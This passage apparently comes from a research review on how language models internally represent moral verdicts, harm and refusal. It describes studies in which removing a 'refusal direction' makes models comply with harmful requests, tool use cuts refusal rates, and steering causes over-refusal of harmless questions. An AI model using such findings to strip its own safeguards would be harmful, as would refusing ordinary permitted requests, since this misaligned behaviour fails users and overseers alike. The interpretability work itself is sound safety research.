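| Prudential | 37 | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | 22 | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Aesthetic | 24 | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking |
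| Epistemic | 24 | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought |

The annotators clearly distinguished moral norms from other norms. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how moral the issue was, they rated the moral pairs 2.8 on average and the pairs about the other four norms 0.2. The descriptive pairs are not about anyone's conduct.

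Each phrase appeared in two main prompts, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". Both began with two example sentences, in which a sunny beach day was good and a flat tire was bad. The model's verdict is the total probability it gives to 14 positive next words, such as "good" and "justified", minus the total for 14 negative ones. Its preference is the verdict on the better version minus the verdict on the worse one.

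### Copying the output of attention heads

Liga and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each before and after instruction tuning, which makes 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for the attention heads that carry the verdict, in three steps:

1. Run the model on the better version, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", and save each head's output.
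2. Run it on the worse version, but replace the output of one head with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the verdict on the worse version moves. This is the head's effect, and the procedure is repeated for every head.

Comparing these effects directly would be misleading. In an earlier set of pairs, at least 86% of the heads in every base model had a larger effect on moral pairs than on the controls. The controls had different prompts, different answer words and descriptive content, and Liga and colleagues could not tell which of these was responsible. Moral content was not, because in a trial with one model the difference disappeared when the controls were about other norms and used the same prompt and answer words. They therefore used each head's share of the total:

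share = |effect of this head| / sum of |effects of all heads|

Suppose a model has three heads, with effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 on a moral pair and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on an etiquette pair. All three heads look twice as important for the moral pair, but the first head's share of the total effect is 0.5 for both pairs.

In each model, Liga and colleagues selected the ten heads that had looked most specifically moral on the earlier set. They then divided the heads' combined share on the new moral pairs by their share on the pairs about other norms. Averaged over the 14 models, this ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The heads selected for looking moral were just as involved in judgments about other norms, such as those concerning tents and hedges. They also did not depend on the word "morally", because without it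 their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

Liga and colleagues also searched for a different set of heads that worked mainly on morality, but found none. When they selected ten new heads using half of the new moral pairs, the ratio on the other half was only 1.04 with the word "morally". For heads selected in the same way on the other norms, the ratio was 1.01 in favour of those norms.

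### Removing the heads

Copying shows that a head can change the verdict. To test whether the verdict depends on these heads, Liga and colleagues replaced the outputs of all ten with their averages. This typically reduced the preference by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other norms when the prompt included the word "morally", and by 18% and 21% when it didn't.

The effect was larger on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, half acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half unacceptable ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms"). Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the model's verdicts on the two groups by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. This is good evidence that the result extends beyond phrases the researchers wrote. More than 60% of the difference remained, so the ten heads are only part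 of the mechanism.

The ten heads' share was about a fifth larger on judgments of conduct than on descriptive pairs, but much of this gap reflects a difference between people and things rather than specialisation in norms. The original descriptive pairs were all about things, such as harvests and strawberries, so Liga and colleagues wrote 58 more in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these new pairs as on judgments of conduct. With the word, their share was about halfway between those for the original descriptive pairs and judgments of conduct. The second explanation therefore holds in a broader form, in which the heads help with judgments of good and bad even when nobody has done anything.

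The opening sentences about the beach and the tire could have contributed to this pattern, since they prompt this kind of evaluation. However, the pattern hardly changed when the prompt was only the phrase followed by "is". With that prompt, the ratio of the heads' share on moral pairs to their share on other norms was 1.05, and removing the heads reduced the preference by 24% and 22%.

### Features that respond to the word "morally"

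The third explanation fails for the heads but works well for features that Liga and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders. These features were more active on moral prompts than on neutral ones, and most of them responded to the word "morally". On descriptive phrases followed by "is morally", including the one about the harvest, they were 70 to 99% as active as on moral phrases. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to 1 to 33% of its original level. With "socially" in its place, activity was typically about half the original level.

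A direction meant to capture moral judgment can partly reflect the wording of the prompts. If the moral prompts end in "morally" and the neutral ones end in "typically", the difference between their mean activations will partly encode the difference between those two words. The resulting direction may separate the two sets perfectly but be useless on a story that never uses the word "morally". Both versions in a minimal pair end in the same word, so subtracting one version's activations from the other's largely avoids the problem.

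### One direction for every verdict

Liga and colleagues built a verdict direction by averaging the difference between the last-token hidden states for the better and worse versions, using half of the moral pairs and half of the pairs about other norms. They then added this direction to the hidden states for the remaining pairs of both kinds and for the descriptive pairs, which they had not used to build it.

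Adding the direction three quarters of the way through the layers made the verdict on both versions of a pair more favourable in all 14 models, usually by 70 to 150% of the original preference between the two versions. This held for moral, other normative and descriptive pairs, with and without the word "morally". Directions built separately from moral pairs and from other norms had cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 with each other. A direction built from the descriptive pairs was nearly as close, with cosines of 0.62 to 0.88.

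The direction moves verdicts on both hedges and cruelty to children, so it hardly depends on the topic, which is a clear success for content independence. But the test also requires bad manners and imprudent shortcuts to behave differently from moral wrongs, and they do not, so the direction is general rather than specifically moral.

Part of this generality follows from the way the verdict is measured. All the pairs share the same answer words. With u again standing for a word's vector, and leaving aside the final rescaling, adding a vector v to the final hidden state changes the lead of "good" over "bad" by

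(u_good − u_bad)ᵀv

The phrase does not appear in this formula, so at the last layer a direction that favours positive words must move every verdict by the same amount. This is not guaranteed three quarters of the way through the model, because non-linear layers follow. But Liga and colleagues found signs that the model has already begun computing its answer there. In eight smaller models, they estimated which direction at that depth makes positive words more likely than negative ones. Reversing it undid most or all of the preference in the Llama models, again for every kind of pair.

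The results for the heads are harder to explain in this way. The ten heads typically contributed only about 2% of the difference between positive and negative words directly, so they must act mostly through later components. Liga and colleagues also removed the positive and negative answer words by presenting the two versions as options A and B and letting the model complete "I choose Option". In this test, removing the ten heads typically took away 24% of the preference on moral pairs and 21% on other norms, compared with 5% and 7% for random heads. But the ten heads had a larger effect than every random set in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs and 7 on other norms. The shared mechanism seems to be involved partly in evaluation and partly in producing evaluative words.

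The direction is also less impressive at reading verdicts in new text than at steering. Liga and colleagues applied an earlier version, built from their first set of moral pairs at a layer nearer the middle, unchanged to ETHICS. The AUROC was 0.67 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.71 in Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller model's own verdicts barely separated the scenarios in that test, so its low score does not necessarily mean that the direction was wrong.

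### Where the model keeps the kind of norm

The models can identify which kind of norm applies. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences, then prompted them to complete phrases containing "is a matter of". Each model gave the annotators' choice the highest probability among words for the five standards, such as "morality", "safety" and "manners", for 81 to 92% of the prompts. Guessing would give 20%.

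This information is also in the hidden state when the prompt only asks for a verdict. To find it in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues used a Jacobian lens. It works much like an LRE, since it averages the slopes from one layer to the last, but it averages them over ordinary text and not over the subjects of one relation. If J is the matrix of average slopes, the direction for moral content is, apart from a rescaling,

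Jᵀ(u_moral − u_other)

where u_moral stands for words such as "morality" and u_other for the words for the other standards. This has the same form as the direction that an LRE with two possible answers reduces to.

Removing this category direction, or replacing it with another standard's, weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11%. Preferences on pairs for the other norms weakened by about half as much or not at all, and those on descriptive pairs barely changed. The pattern held in seven of the eight models, but almost only when the prompt did not contain "morally". Moral content therefore has its own effect on the verdict, though a small one compared with that of the general direction.

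Liga and colleagues got a different result when they added a category direction, which is the average state for moral phrases minus the average state for other norms. Adding it made all 14 models more likely to call something a moral matter, but when the prompt asked for a verdict, it made the verdict on every kind of pair less favourable. The likely reason is that moral phrases often mention harm, so the direction also carries some of the meaning of "this is bad". Steering with a direction for moral content may therefore make a model more negative, which could be mistaken for making it more moral.

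The category information reflects more than topic. Liga and colleagues wrote twin phrases that differ only in who might be hurt, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs gave the higher moral score to the version about the child in about 90% of 35 such twins. But the kind of norm was just as easy to read from the output of ten random heads, so this information is not specific to the original ten.

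These results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, tested on short English phrases and single sentences. Even the instruction-tuned models completed plain text, without the chat format that marks a user's message. The results show how models finish a sentence about an act, and a chat assistant discussing a long and complicated situation may work differently.

### Whether the direction is only sentiment

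If the verdict direction also covers harvests and raffles, it may simply represent valence, how pleasant or unpleasant something is. In text, valence usually appears as positive or negative sentiment, which models also represent with a direction. According to *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), removing a single sentiment direction eliminated 76% of models' above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews. Removing it only at commas, where the models had apparently summarised the sentiment of the preceding words, caused nearly half of that loss.

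Larger models also organise emotions by valence. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, who computed vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories about each one. The direction along which these vectors varied most correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how positive the emotions are. A model therefore has a general way to represent good and bad, even when no moral judgment is involved.

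However, sentiment also involves more than one direction. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events in different tones and for different audiences. They averaged the differences between the models' representations of the positive and negative versions to get a shared sentiment direction. They then averaged the differences for new events within each group of tones or audiences. In three models, these averages had a median cosine of 0.95 to 0.98 with the shared direction. But for an individual event, the shared direction typically accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

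Averaging explains how both can be true. Suppose the differences for two events are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), and the average for another set of similar events would be almost the same. Yet the direction (1, 0) accounts for only a fifth of the squared length of each difference, because 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2. The other parts cancel in the average. In Du and colleagues' data, these parts depended on tone and audience, so they were not just noise.

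Liga and colleagues' verdict directions are also averages, so the cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 between them show only that moral and other verdicts share a direction on average. Most of the difference between comforting and mocking a child could still lie outside that direction.

Other experiments confirm that sentiment has more than one direction. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports that a valence direction built from nine short emotional stories and their paraphrases classified the sentiment of film reviews with an AUROC of 0.83. In one model, a probe using the whole hidden state scored 0.909. After the researchers removed the valence direction and retrained the probe, it still scored 0.907. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that in two other small models, the valence direction changed from layer to layer and depended on the stories used to find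 it. So even if the verdict direction is a valence direction, it is probably one of several.

### Good deeds and good grammar

People call kind acts, correct sentences and valuable watches "good" without confusing these kinds of value. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models also keep them apart. It described each of 17 acts, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, in four versions with more and more grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

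In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.46. The model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.8 on a scale from −10 to 10, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water at 9.3. Its moral ratings, however, were unrelated to grammar and had a 0.97 correlation with people's. Morality also affected the grammar ratings of other open models, but mostly not those of closed models.

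The confusion was also visible inside the models. Cho and colleagues found separate directions for moral value and for grammar by contrasting good and bad examples of each. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the sentences' scores along the two directions had a correlation of 0.75. Intervening on the moral direction repaired the grammar ratings. The intervention was a strong one, because simple removal gave unreliable results. They subtracted twice the usual amount, which reverses the hidden state's component along the direction:

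h′ = h − 2(h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the models represented everything good on a single scale, bad grammar should have lowered the moral ratings too, but it did not. The models therefore represent at least some kinds of value separately, although moral value, or the valence that comes with it, influences the others. This fits Liga and colleagues' account of a general direction plus some separate information about the kind of norm.

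Cho and colleagues found similar leakage into ratings of economic value, but that test is weaker. The sentences mentioned an object in passing, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation, and the correct answer was the price of the watch. A model that rated the donation instead may have misunderstood an odd question. The test included no human ratings to show whether people would do the same.

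### Goodness, truth and agreement

Another possibility is that the direction represents agreement. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". In a middle layer, the direction along which its hidden states varied most had a correlation of 0.89 with its answers.

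Adding this direction also made the model rate news headlines as more positive. Shared answer words cannot explain this, since the model answered with the letters A and B for the statements and M and N for the headlines. The direction also raised the model's ratings when the model answered with a number from 0 to 9, which a preference for the first option would not explain. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a shared evaluation than steering in which every answer is a word like "good" or "bad". Lu and colleagues found the same effect in seven other instruction-tuned models.

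The direction also tracked simple facts. When the model judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, its hidden states' scores along this direction had a correlation of 0.995 with their scores along a direction fitted on those judgments. Lu and colleagues conclude that one axis represents both what is good and what the model accepts as true. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if true and false statements form two tight groups, any two directions that separate the groups will give highly correlated scores, even if they have little else in common. But steering did affect factual answers. When steered toward the wrong answer, the model claimed that "ice" comes before "house" because I comes before H.

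Agreement differs from goodness in a statement like "Torture is wrong", where a model should agree with a negative judgment. The replies in Ying and colleagues' "ethical truth" prompts could likewise reflect either one. Agreement is a less natural explanation for Liga and colleagues' results, since a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground" is not a claim to agree or disagree with. Their verdict direction and that of Lu and colleagues probably share something closer to a favourable or unfavourable attitude than to agreement.

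To separate this attitude from moral approval, experiments would need cases in which the right act is unpleasant. Suppose a patient's tumour has grown. Her doctor would be right to tell her so, although the news is bad, and wrong to cheer her by saying that the tumour has gone. The lie should score higher along a direction for valence, but the truth should score higher along a direction for moral verdicts. None of these experiments systematically varies pleasantness and rightness independently, and in most of their examples the better act is also more pleasant to read about.

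## From harmful request to refusal

Chat assistants usually refuse the requests they identify as harmful, so it is hard to tell whether they represent harm and refusal separately. Harm and refusal don't coincide when a model mistakenly refuses a harmless question, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, or answers a harmful one. Much of what researchers know about the link comes from comparing these mistakes with correct responses.

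### Three accounts of the link

Suppose one direction gives each request a harm score and another gives it a refusal score, and the model declines when the refusal score is positive. There are three simple accounts of how the scores are related:

- Single direction: harm and refusal are the same thing inside the model. Whatever raises one score raises the other, so a harmless request that the model refuses must look harmful to it.
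- Fixed offset: the refusal score is the harm score plus a constant b. The scores may come from different directions or tokens, but one more unit of harm always adds the same amount to the refusal score, whatever the topic or setting.
- Threshold: refusal is a separate decision that switches on when the harm score passes a cutoff. Below the cutoff, extra harm makes no difference, and the cutoff may vary with the situation.

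The offset account is the linear one. With two possible answers, an LRE reduces to a direction w and a constant c. Here w would be the harm direction and c would be b.

Four made-up requests show how hard it is to tell the offset and threshold accounts apart. The offset is −4 and the threshold is 4:

| Harm score | Refusal score, fixed offset | Refusal score, threshold | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
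| 1 | −3 | −3 | Answers |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | Answers |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | Refuses |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | Refuses |

The model behaves identically in both columns, so researchers can't tell them apart by counting refusals. They have to look at the scores inside the model or check whether the cutoff stays in the same place. If the model refused only the last request in some other setting, b would have to drop to about −6, so the offset would not be fixed.

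### A single direction for refusal

The single-direction account looked strong in 2024, when Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse far fewer harmful ones. With the direction added, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

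Perhaps the model now represented yoga as harmful. Or perhaps it had only started to refuse, and produced the sort of reason that usually follows. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and answered nearly all of the harmless ones. The direction therefore mixes two things:

difference of means = difference in harm + difference in refusal

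The name "refusal direction" has stuck, although Arditi and colleagues built it from labels for harm.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

A chat prompt does not end with the user's last word. The software adds a few fixed tokens, which mark the end of the message and the start of the assistant's reply. Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. They took refused harmful requests as one cluster and answered harmless requests as another, then looked at which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to:

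| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Refusing a harmless request | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Zhao and colleagues found that at the end of the instruction, hidden states group by whether the request is harmful, while a few tokens later they group by whether the model is about to refuse. If harm and refusal were a single direction, the grouping should be the same at both positions. In Llama 2, the harm direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

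Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would distinguish them. They asked the model whether a given request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it unchanged. For making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

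A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" is not a true refusal, because a model that refused would not answer the question. They replied that the refusal direction mostly encodes a tendency to produce refusal words. They added that when the question doesn't specify the two possible answers, a steered model sometimes declines to respond and sometimes says something like "No". The refusal direction may therefore be closer to a push toward certain opening words than to a decision not to help, much as the general verdict direction partly favours positive words.

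The evidence that the harm direction changes judgments is stronger in some models than in others. In a similar test, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's replies. It reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that standardised the size of the added vector and included random directions for comparison.

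The cosine between the harm and refusal directions also depends heavily on which tokens they are taken from. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction at a later token. When both directions came from the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.977, but this is weak evidence about the model because the prompts used for the two directions overlapped.

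Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, partly avoided this problem. They computed the refusal direction from harmful requests alone, by comparing those a model refused with those it answered. At the end of the prompt, the cosine between the refusal and harm directions was still 76 to 97% of the maximum that noise in their estimates allowed. But they computed the harm direction by comparing harmful requests with benign ones. Models refuse harmful requests much more often, so this late in the prompt the harm direction probably includes some refusal. The result is compatible with harm and refusal being distinct at the end of the instruction and hard to separate by the time the reply begins.

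Some refusals do not fit this account well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) built a direction in the same way as Arditi and colleagues and found that harmless requests a model had wrongly refused lay among the answered requests. But Zhao and colleagues, who measured at the end of the prompt, found such requests among the refused ones. A difference in layer might explain the discrepancy, or some refusals may hardly involve this direction.

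### What refusal responds to

If refusal is a separate decision, it could draw on everything the model represents about right and wrong, or only on a narrower signal of harm. The harm signal does play a part. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that removing a harm direction at one middle layer reduced refusals of harmful requests from about 94% to 60%. Removing it near the start or end of the model had a much smaller effect. Even after the middle-layer removal, the model still refused most harmful requests. This could mean that refusal also depends on something besides harm, or only that the model encodes harm in more than one place.

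Reblitz-Richardson tested what else refusal uses, mainly in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The experiment used 42 pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite verdicts. For example, one request might ask for help embezzling an employer's funds, and its partner for help keeping honest records of them. Copying internal information from one request to its partner changes both the refusal score and a judgment score at the end of the prompt. The judgment score is measured along a direction that separates states that come before approving judgments from those that come before disapproving ones.

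The next step was to copy only part of the information. If h_A and h_B are the vectors for two partners, the partial copy is

h_A + P_k(h_B − h_A)

where P_k keeps only the part of the difference that lies along k directions for moral content. The result is a share of the full effect:

transfer = change in the score from the partial copy / change from the full copy

Suppose that copying everything raises the judgment score by 10 and copying three moral directions raises it by 4.6. The transfer is then 0.46. These are the averages for OLMo-3:

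| Moral directions copied | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying a wider slice of moral content keeps increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal levels off at about a quarter. Copying a single harm direction gave a transfer to refusal of 0.33, at least as high as for any of the moral slices. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm and is largely unaffected by the rest of the moral content the model uses for its judgments.

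The negative half of this conclusion has better support than the positive half. A transfer of 0.33 leaves two thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained by the harm direction, and the study doesn't identify what accounts for it. A fixed offset can't fill the gap. The same constant b would apply to both requests in a pair, so it would cancel when one is compared with the other:

(harm_B + b) − (harm_A + b) = harm_B − harm_A

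Either something besides harm influences refusal, or the harm direction is a poor estimate of the harm that the model registers.

With 16 moral directions, the 95% confidence interval for the transfer to refusal ran from 0.13 to 0.41, well below the average for judgment. But Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the gaps between judgment and refusal in the table. A related measure of the contrast was 0.21, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo-3 also rarely refuses. In one test it declined only about 17% of the most serious requests, so the experiment shows more about what changes a score inside the model than about what changes its behaviour.

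This causal result comes from one model, and Llama-3.1-8B gave a different one. In Llama, moral content transferred to refusal at 0.85 and to judgment at 0.79, while the harm direction alone transferred to refusal at 0.59. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to draw on moral content about as broadly as judgment does. Removing Llama's refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions made almost no difference. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction reduced accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.73.

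In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer to refusal was 0.54, compared with 0.38 for harm alone. However, 19 pairs were too few to show whether refusal responds as broadly as judgment. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational. While the model was reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the remaining moral content.

Comparing the directions for refusal and judgment would not have revealed these differences. At the end of the prompt, the cosine between them was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama. Llama has the lowest cosine, yet its refusals respond most broadly to moral content. Reblitz-Richardson describes the low values in OLMo-3 and Llama as active separation, but one would also expect such values from unrelated directions. The hidden states at this token vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions in these three models, and in 15 dimensions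 random pairs of directions have a typical cosine of about 1/√15, or 0.26.

OLMo's developers also released copies of the model from different points in its training, which show when each direction appears. The directions for moral content had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. Chat training then rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction of the finished assistant had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model, about twice the level expected by chance. In OLMo-3, at least, refusal seems to come mostly from chat training, which added it to a model that could already distinguish right from wrong. This favours treating refusal as a decision separate from moral judgment.

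### Many kinds of harm and refusal

Requests involving fraud, violence or invasions of privacy can all lead to refusal, and a model can refuse by citing a policy, asking for clarification or changing the subject. The relation between harmful requests and refusals is therefore many-to-many, and the model could represent either side with more than one direction.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to racial hate, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes had an average accuracy of 0.90 on new prompts of the same kinds. Their weight vectors also pointed in similar directions. At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length.

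The design of the experiment makes this result likely. Each probe learned from ten harmful prompts of its own kind and ten safe prompts, but the safe prompts were the same for all 55 probes. If m_k is the average state for harm of kind k and s is the average state for the safe prompts, the difference of means is

m_k − s

and s appears in every one of the 55 differences. A probe could do well by recognising the ten safe prompts and learn little about its own kind of harm. On harmful prompts and mathematics problems from other sources, the accuracy fell to 0.65. The probe for weapons also responded strongly to words such as "Halifax" and "spokesman".

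Two further results from the same study are evidence against a single harm direction that controls refusal. After removing each probe's direction, Shah and colleagues could train a second probe that was also highly accurate, so one direction did not hold all the information. Removing all 55 directions barely changed the share of safe responses to harmful requests, which rose from 0.89 to 0.91. If refusal depended mainly on these directions, the share should have dropped.

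Zhao and colleagues also report that harm directions differ across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. In an exploratory online report, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace (2026) used 1,000 prompts for each of seven categories. The directions were related but did not merge at any point in training, and the direction for privacy violations stayed furthest from the rest.

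Their report also shows that a high AUROC can be misleading. The harm directions scored about 0.9 even in copies of the model saved at the very start of training, when it could hardly have learned what any words meant. When the researchers had the test prompts rewritten in different vocabulary, these early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Much of the apparent success therefore came from individual words, although the fully trained model also did well on the rewritten prompts.

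In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Many were unrelated to harm, such as declining because a question lacks essential information or asks for something the model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and refusals on safety grounds grouped separately from those due to missing information or ability.

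Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusals. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control. The similarity may be partly an artefact, because they added the directions strongly enough to bring refusal rates close to 100%, which leaves little room for differences. Removing the safety direction was more selective. It nearly eliminated refusals on most safety topics, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the time in the categories unrelated to safety. Harm cannot explain why a model declines an incomplete question, so all three accounts of how harm leads to refusal apply only to refusals of harmful requests.

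Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on refusal instead of averaging over prompts. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, they found whole cones of directions that influence refusal, with up to five dimensions. A five-dimensional cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + λ₃b₃ + λ₄b₄ + λ₅b₅, where no λ is negative

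Here the b's are perpendicular vectors, each promoting refusal by itself. A negative λ would push against refusal, so the set is a cone and not a full five-dimensional space. The effect became less reliable as the number of dimensions increased, especially in smaller models.

A linear refusal score can produce a cone, so finding a cone does not rule out that refusal is linear. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, x and y, and the refusal score is x + y − 4. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or any positive combination of them raises the score, so these directions form a cone. Yet the score uses only one direction, (1, 1). A cone therefore shows that several directions can influence refusal, but not whether the model adds their influences or combines them in a more complicated way.

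Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the directions work independently of each other. Perpendicular directions can still interact, because later layers are nonlinear. When the researchers removed one refusal direction, a perpendicular one often became weaker in later layers. They then searched for directions that left each other unchanged throughout the model, and still found several that affected refusal, though the effects weakened as they added more. These directions are better evidence of separate contributions to refusal than the cones are. However, the researchers used the same target responses in every search, so, as they acknowledge, the directions may not capture fully distinct mechanisms.

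### A threshold that moves

Refusal scores rise steadily with harm under the offset account and jump under the threshold account. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured refusal scores in units of their standard deviation among 10,000 benign prompts. Requests that the model answered scored 2.5 to 3.1, and those it refused scored 6.3 to 8.3. Harm scores followed a similar pattern. The gap in refusal scores is only weak evidence for a threshold, because sorting requests by outcome would produce some gap even if the scores rose steadily.

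A linear relation also has to be symmetrical. If adding some amount of harm raises the refusal score by 2, removing the same amount should lower it by 2. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 36 closely matched pairs of requests. Copying in information from the more harmful request raised the refusal score by 0.14 on average, while copying from the less harmful one changed it by −0.01, which was indistinguishable from zero. At earlier layers, copying in either direction had consistent effects, so refusal appears to be determined before the layer that was tested first. It is hard to describe a decision that becomes fixed partway through the model as a constant added to harm.

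The best evidence on thresholds comes from assistants that can use tools, such as programs for sending an email or transferring money. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. They presented each request once as a conversation and once as a task to carry out with tools. Every model refused less often when it was given the request as a tool task. The refusal rate fell from 94% to 78% in Gemma-4-12B, and from 94% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the drop occurred once the prompt listed the tools, even when it also included an instruction to answer in ordinary prose.

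One possible explanation is that the models no longer recognise harm when they have tools. To check this, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted a harm direction in each setting and tested it in the other on held-out requests. Directions from conversation had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.91 on tool requests, and directions from tool use had 0.73 to 0.94 on conversations. In four of the eight models, the direction from conversation did better on tool requests than the direction from tool use. These results support content independence and consistency across settings, although all the requests came from one benchmark.

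The directions were less alike than these scores suggest. Their cosines ranged from 0.22 to 0.71, whereas directions fitted on two halves of the requests in the same setting had cosines of 0.94 to 0.99. As with truth directions, probes with a low cosine can still rank cases similarly, but here part of the underlying computation differs too. Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much each neuron in the late layers contributed to the harm score. In seven of the models, these contributions correlated at 0.96 or higher between halves of the requests in the same setting, but only at 0.11 to 0.45 between conversation and tool use.

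Since harm remained readable, the drop in refusals had to come mostly from how the models used that information. Rodríguez and colleagues compared requests with the same harm score in conversation and in tool use. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. They also estimated the score at which each model refuses half the time, which was higher for tool use in all eight models. With tools, refusal rates rose abruptly around this score. In conversation, the models refused so often that five of them stayed above half across the whole range of harmful requests.

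These comparisons assume that a harm score means the same thing in both settings, which may not be true. In the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, 81 to 100% of requests had a lower harm score with tools than in conversation. The shift was no larger than the shift along a typical random direction, so it may have nothing to do with harm. Correcting for it would strengthen the result by making the difference between the settings larger. If tool use lowers every harm score by 1 without changing the model's estimate of how harmful the request is, a cutoff of 5 with tools corresponds to a cutoff of 6 in conversation.

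The researchers also measured refusal differently in the two settings. With tools, they checked whether the model called the harmful function, while in conversation another language model judged the reply. This difference could account for some of the gap, but probably not for a drop from 94% to 10%.

This evidence contradicts the fixed-offset account. A linear formula could still work if each setting had its own offset, but b would then depend on whether tools are present, and perhaps on much else, which amounts to a movable threshold. The refusal score may still rise steadily within each setting. Rodríguez and colleagues found a step in how often the models refuse, and the made-up requests show that steadily rising scores can produce such a step.

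Training might make the link between harm and refusal more regular. *HARC* (2026) starts from the finding that the two directions are separable and fine-tunes a model to couple them. It reports better safety with no loss of general ability. If such a coupling also held when the model has tools, the offset account would describe that model better than it describes those researchers have studied so far.

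## How values combine in dilemmas and ethical frameworks

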